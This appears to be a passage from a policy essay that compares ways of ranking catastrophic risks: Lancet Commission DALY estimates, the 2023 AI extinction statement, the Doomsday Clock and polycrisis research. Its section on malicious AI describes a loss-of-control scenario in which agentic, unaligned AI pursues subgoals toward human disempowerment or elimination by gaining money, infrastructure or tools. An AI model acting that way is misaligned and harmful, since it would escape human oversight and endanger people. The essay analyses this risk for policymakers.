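| Income inequality | Major catastrophic | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious AI | Extinction potential | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | Extinction potential | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | Major catastrophic | 1.89 billion |
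| Natural pandemics | Major catastrophic | Over 1 billion |

Covid-19 caused the loss of roughly half a billion disability-adjusted life years, so the harm from malicious AI works out to about 21 such pandemics and the harm from obesity to 46. By this measure, AI and nuclear war are almost equally harmful, as many readers of the 2023 statement assumed, and at least three everyday problems are more harmful than either.

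The Commission also limited its pandemic entry to natural pandemics and counted diseases that someone designs with AI under AI. The 2023 statement doesn't specify which kind of pandemic the signatories had in mind.

### Why extinction still needs its own level

A separate level for two of the threats may be useful even if every threat has a number, because the number can't distinguish extinction from other ways of losing the same amount of health. Europa Press puts the avoidable deaths from nuclear conflict at about 133 million, roughly 1.5% of 9 billion people. The same figure would result from a war certain to kill 1.5% of humanity, a 15% chance of a war that kills one person in ten, or a 1.5% chance of a war that kills everyone.

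DALYs also normally count only the years that the dead would otherwise have lived, and leave out people who would have been born later. Killing everyone therefore counts as only about 1% worse than killing 99% of people. Someone who gives future generations great weight would regard the deaths of that last 1% as most of the harm.

Readers can see from the top level that the DALY figures for those two threats leave something out, but not how much it should count. A health minister can see that obesity has more than twice the avoidable burden of AI and that AI, unlike obesity, could end the species, but can't tell from the list how many DALYs the second fact is worth. Readers who saw only the usual coverage had an even harder choice, because without a figure they could treat the top two threats as outranking everything else or set them aside as impossible to compare.

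The levels could also affect spending if officials tend to split money evenly, as people in the allocation experiments did. An even split among all 17 entries would give AI about 6% of the money, while an even split between the two levels, and then within each, would give it 25%.

### What the figures can't do

The totals can't be added because they overlap, as separate estimates of extinction risk do. If a man with obesity and high blood pressure dies of a heart attack 20 years early, and treating either condition would have saved him, the same 20 years count under both threats. Dockrill reports a baseline forecast of 246 billion DALYs for all disease and injury up to 2100, but dividing the sum of the 17 threats by that figure would give a meaningless percentage.

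Cost is missing as well. In terms of the rule *p* × *s* × *r*, the Commission estimated how much harm the best plausible policies would prevent in total, whereas *r* concerns what the next unit of money would prevent. Suppose it took $23.1 trillion to reach the best future for obesity and $1 trillion to reach the best future for AI. Preventing a DALY would then cost $1,000 for obesity and about $96 for AI, so AI would be the better buy on average despite its smaller total. (These costs are invented.)

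Comparing far-apart best and worst futures can also exaggerate what new policy would achieve. For climate change, the Commission compared warming of about 1.8°C with warming of 4.4°C, but the UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C. If health losses rose linearly with temperature, moving from 2.8°C to 1.8°C would save 1/2.6 of the 1.89 billion DALYs, or about 0.7 billion, which is below the Commission's threshold for a major catastrophic threat. The estimate leaves out drought, displacement and mental illness, so the true gain could be larger.

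The figure for AI has the weakest foundations. The Commission relied on the XPT, in which the specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI (3%) was 7.5 times the superforecasters' (about 0.4%). If the DALY figure is proportional to the chance of extinction, AI's place in the ranking depends on which forecasters one believes. If the 10.4 billion rested entirely on the superforecasters' estimate, switching to the specialists' would raise it to 78 billion, more than three times the figure for obesity. If it rested entirely on the specialists' estimate, switching to the superforecasters' would cut it to 1.4 billion, less than the figure for climate change.

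Nuclear war has slightly firmer evidence. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, quotes the Commission's count of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. Forecasters can reason from these incidents, although nobody knows how close most of the close calls were.

The Commission's reasons for leaving threats out are also debatable. Its exclusion of asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely this century is straightforward. It excluded mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger. Both reasons also apply to an AI that escapes human control and kills everyone, but the Commission included that threat. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary of a podcast with the co-chair, calls malicious AI a "wildcard" that the Commission had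 to take into account. Including AI because of its importance is reasonable, but the Commission used a different standard to exclude mirror life.

### Malicious AI and loss of control

The Commission's category of "malicious AI" is wider than its name suggests. It covers more than people using AI to do harm, which many reports called "malicious use". The routes to catastrophe that Cribb describes include AI-designed diseases, the collapse of government and the deliberate destruction of financial systems. The final route is loss of control through what the Commission calls "agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence". Such systems might adopt subgoals that lead to "human disempowerment or elimination", particularly if they gained access to money, infrastructure or physical tools.

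This matters for spending because the remedies differ. Screening orders of synthetic DNA and limiting who can use a model both work against malicious people. Neither does much about a system that pursues an aim its developers never intended, and such a system needn't be malicious. An official who went by the label could spend the whole AI budget on misuse and believe this spending addressed the 10.4 billion DALYs. The 2023 statement is clearer, since "extinction from AI" doesn't imply that a person has to intend it.

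### What reached the headlines

The Commission gave much more detail than the 2023 statement, but headlines simplified both in much the same way. Of eight articles published within three days of the launch, seven had titles about human extinction, humanity's survival or the end of the world. The other, from Europa Press, had a title about 17 threats that will decide human health. None of the titles mentioned obesity, the largest avoidable burden on the list.

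Some headlines also left out nuclear war, one of the two top threats. Kommersant's *The Lancet* (2026) reported in Russian that AI could destroy humanity by 2100. Euronews' *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (2026) included both dangers in its headline, but the social media version named only AI.

News coverage usually mentioned the low probability, but a line or two further down. Common Dreams put "extinction threat" in its title and quoted directly below it that "the likelihood of both dangers remains low". According to *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026), The Lancet's own editorial had described the possible harm as an apocalypse, so journalists didn't have to invent the alarm. Stanford Medicine also simplified the project when it introduced an interview with Murray, calling it a commission on "existential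 and catastrophic risks" and giving AI, synthetic biology and nuclear risk as examples.

A careful list can therefore look careless by the time it reaches the public. Its detail is still useful to ministry staff who read past the headline, and they draw up the budgets. But the document took dozens of experts three years to produce, and few voters will ever open it.

The Commission also wants a permanent monitor to update its estimates. Without one, a government in 2030 would be using AI forecasts made in 2022.

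### The Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published the Doomsday Clock since 1947, when it stood at seven minutes to midnight and represented only the nuclear danger. The Bulletin added climate change in 2007 and now also considers biological threats and AI. In January 2026 it moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest they have ever been. A board of specialists discusses the year's events and agrees on a time without using a formula.

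The Clock goes much further in grouping than the 2023 statement, because it turns several dangers into one number. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1% from nuclear weapons and 0.5% from AI, and that the two are independent. The chance of at least one is

1 − (0.99 × 0.995) ≈ 1.5%

If a treaty cuts the nuclear risk from 1% to 0.5% while the AI risk doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the combined risk is still 1.5%. A clock that tracked the combined risk perfectly wouldn't move, although a government should by then be shifting money and staff toward AI.

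Anders Sandberg, a researcher on existential risk, has criticised the Doomsday Clock for mixing a "grab bag" of threats, which he thinks can leave people paralysed. He thinks people do better with smaller problems, such as preventing the accidental detonation of a nuclear weapon. The journalist Alex Barasch complained in Slate that permanent high alert helps neither policy nor science, and that the Bulletin had not tried to quantify its method. The setting also depends on when the board meets. The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the next change, in 1963, moved it back to twelve.

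The Bulletin partly answers the first complaint by discussing the dangers one by one in the long statement it publishes with each Doomsday Clock setting. In 2026 it called for talks between Washington and Moscow on nuclear arsenals, international action to prevent mirror life, and guidelines on military AI. (The Lancet Commission left mirror life off its list the same year.) Officials who read the full statement get specific proposals, which the 2023 statement doesn't offer.

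An official can learn from the Clock's setting only that one board of specialists thinks the world is in more danger than a year ago. The 2023 statement can't show a change over time. The Clock also gets a great deal of attention, and newspapers around the world report a change of four seconds. One drawback is that the setting carries the authority of only one board, whereas the statement had hundreds of signatories from rival companies and different fields.

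### A demand without a comparison

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, defined as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build such AI safely and controllably.

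Every danger listed in the preamble to the Statement on Superintelligence is a possible effect of superintelligence, from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to national security risks and extinction. The statement doesn't compare AI with pandemics, nuclear war or anything else, so it is hard to misquote as a claim that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war. Someone who cares mainly about civil liberties can sign it without accepting any ranking of catastrophes.

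The demand itself takes about 30 words, only eight more than the 2023 statement, so naming a policy added little length, but it did lose some signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed both statements. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed only the first; the second called for a halt to work their companies were doing. But the newer statement attracted people the first had not, including Prince Harry, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 100,000 people have signed it, but this number isn't comparable with the few hundred in 2023 because the organisers invited the general public to sign.

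The prohibition is much more informative to a legislator than a call for priority, since a legislator can draft a bill from it or vote against one. The drafter would still have to decide how many scientists make a consensus and who measures public support. The statement is almost no help to someone dividing money among dangers, because a ban would need inspectors and lawyers, and the statement doesn't specify how much to spend on them or what to cut.

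### Dangers that change each other's odds

All of these lists, including the Lancet Commission's, treat each danger largely as a separate item. The Commission urged governments to tackle its 17 threats together because they interact, but it calculated the burden of each one separately. Other researchers start with how the threats interact.

In 2013 Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described a scenario they called a double catastrophe. Governments cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which they must keep replacing. Then a war or pandemic disrupts society so badly that the spraying stops. Within years, temperatures rise to where they would have been without it, and the rapid warming hits people who are already struggling to recover. A list with separate entries for war and climate would leave out the worst part of this scenario, which is the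 effect of the two together.

*Global Polycrisis* (2024), by Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues, distinguishes slow stresses, such as warming or inequality, from the sudden triggers that push a stressed system into crisis. Crises in different systems can become connected in three ways. One stress may weaken several systems at once, a crisis in one system may set off a crisis in another, or two crises may keep feeding each other. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global catastrophic risk 2024* (2024) devotes an article to one such pair, climate change and nuclear weapons.

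This work can tell an official where one purchase reduces several risks, or where a success in one office depends on another. Suppose a nuclear war has a 1% chance in a normal decade and a 3% chance in a decade with a severe pandemic, because governments are weaker and more suspicious. If one decade in ten has such a pandemic, the overall chance is

(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 3%) = 1.2%

Preventing the pandemics would lower it to 1%, cutting the nuclear risk by a sixth without any change in nuclear policy.

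The 3% in this example is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure. Forecasters already disagree enormously about single dangers, and to estimate a conditional probability they must judge one unprecedented event in the aftermath of another. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from three for three dangers to 136 (17 × 16 ÷ 2) for the Commission's 17, before anyone considers three at a time. Researchers on polycrisis therefore mostly produce maps of causes, which help in choosing what to study or protect. These maps don't rank the dangers for a finance ministry, and a map with 136 links can't reach the public the way a one-sentence statement did through newspapers in May 2023.

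Separate entries can be informative without numbers. The Global Challenges Foundation opens each section of its annual report with two pages on a risk's background, recent developments and existing governance, or the lack of it. An official can use these pages to find dangers that no institution is responsible for, without anyone having to agree on which danger is worst.

### Why the short sentence left so much out

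The best defence of the 2023 statement is that people who disagree about how likely these dangers are can jointly sign only a statement that gives no probabilities. A typical XPT superforecaster couldn't have signed a statement that AI had at least a 1% chance of causing extinction this century. If the organisers had ranked AI above nuclear war, they would also have lost people who thought both deserved urgent attention but disagreed with that order.

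Each extra claim shrinks the group. Suppose 350 people are willing to sign a sentence, and each further claim is acceptable to 80% of those who remain. After five more claims the number is

350 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 115

In practice the loss would probably be smaller, because the same people would object to several of the claims. But the best-known people might be among the first to leave, just as the heads of the AI companies left when the request became a prohibition.

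The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that leaving reasons out can be a virtue. In what he calls an incompletely theorised agreement, people accept the same conclusion for different reasons, without first settling those reasons. Judges on a panel often decide cases this way. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that, during preparations for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, its supporters agreed on the rights provided that nobody asked them why. On this view, signatories with very different estimates of the risk can all be right to support the 2023 statement, if even the lowest estimate justifies more effort than governments were making.

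However, a vague agreement can hide disagreement about the conclusion. Bruce Schneier signed even though he didn't believe that AI threatened extinction. Once governments accept that AI is a priority, they also have to decide how much to spend and on what, and the signatories never agreed on either. The short sentence was well suited to getting AI onto the agenda in 2023, but it is little help in setting budgets in 2026.

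The need for a coalition also better explains the statement's lack of numbers than its lack of a caveat. The organisers could have added that the three dangers differ in likelihood and in what to do about them, and almost every signatory would have agreed, whatever their estimates. The caveat would have made the sentence longer and weaker, and judging by the coverage of the Lancet Commission, many headline writers would have left it out. But officials who read the original statement would have seen it.

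Organisers could publish probabilities without asking signatories to agree on them. Everyone would sign the same short sentence, then privately give their own estimates for AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and the organisers would publish the median and spread for each. Some signatories would give no estimates, and reporters would probably quote the highest number. But the coalition would stay as broad as before, and readers could see whether its members thought the three dangers were equal.
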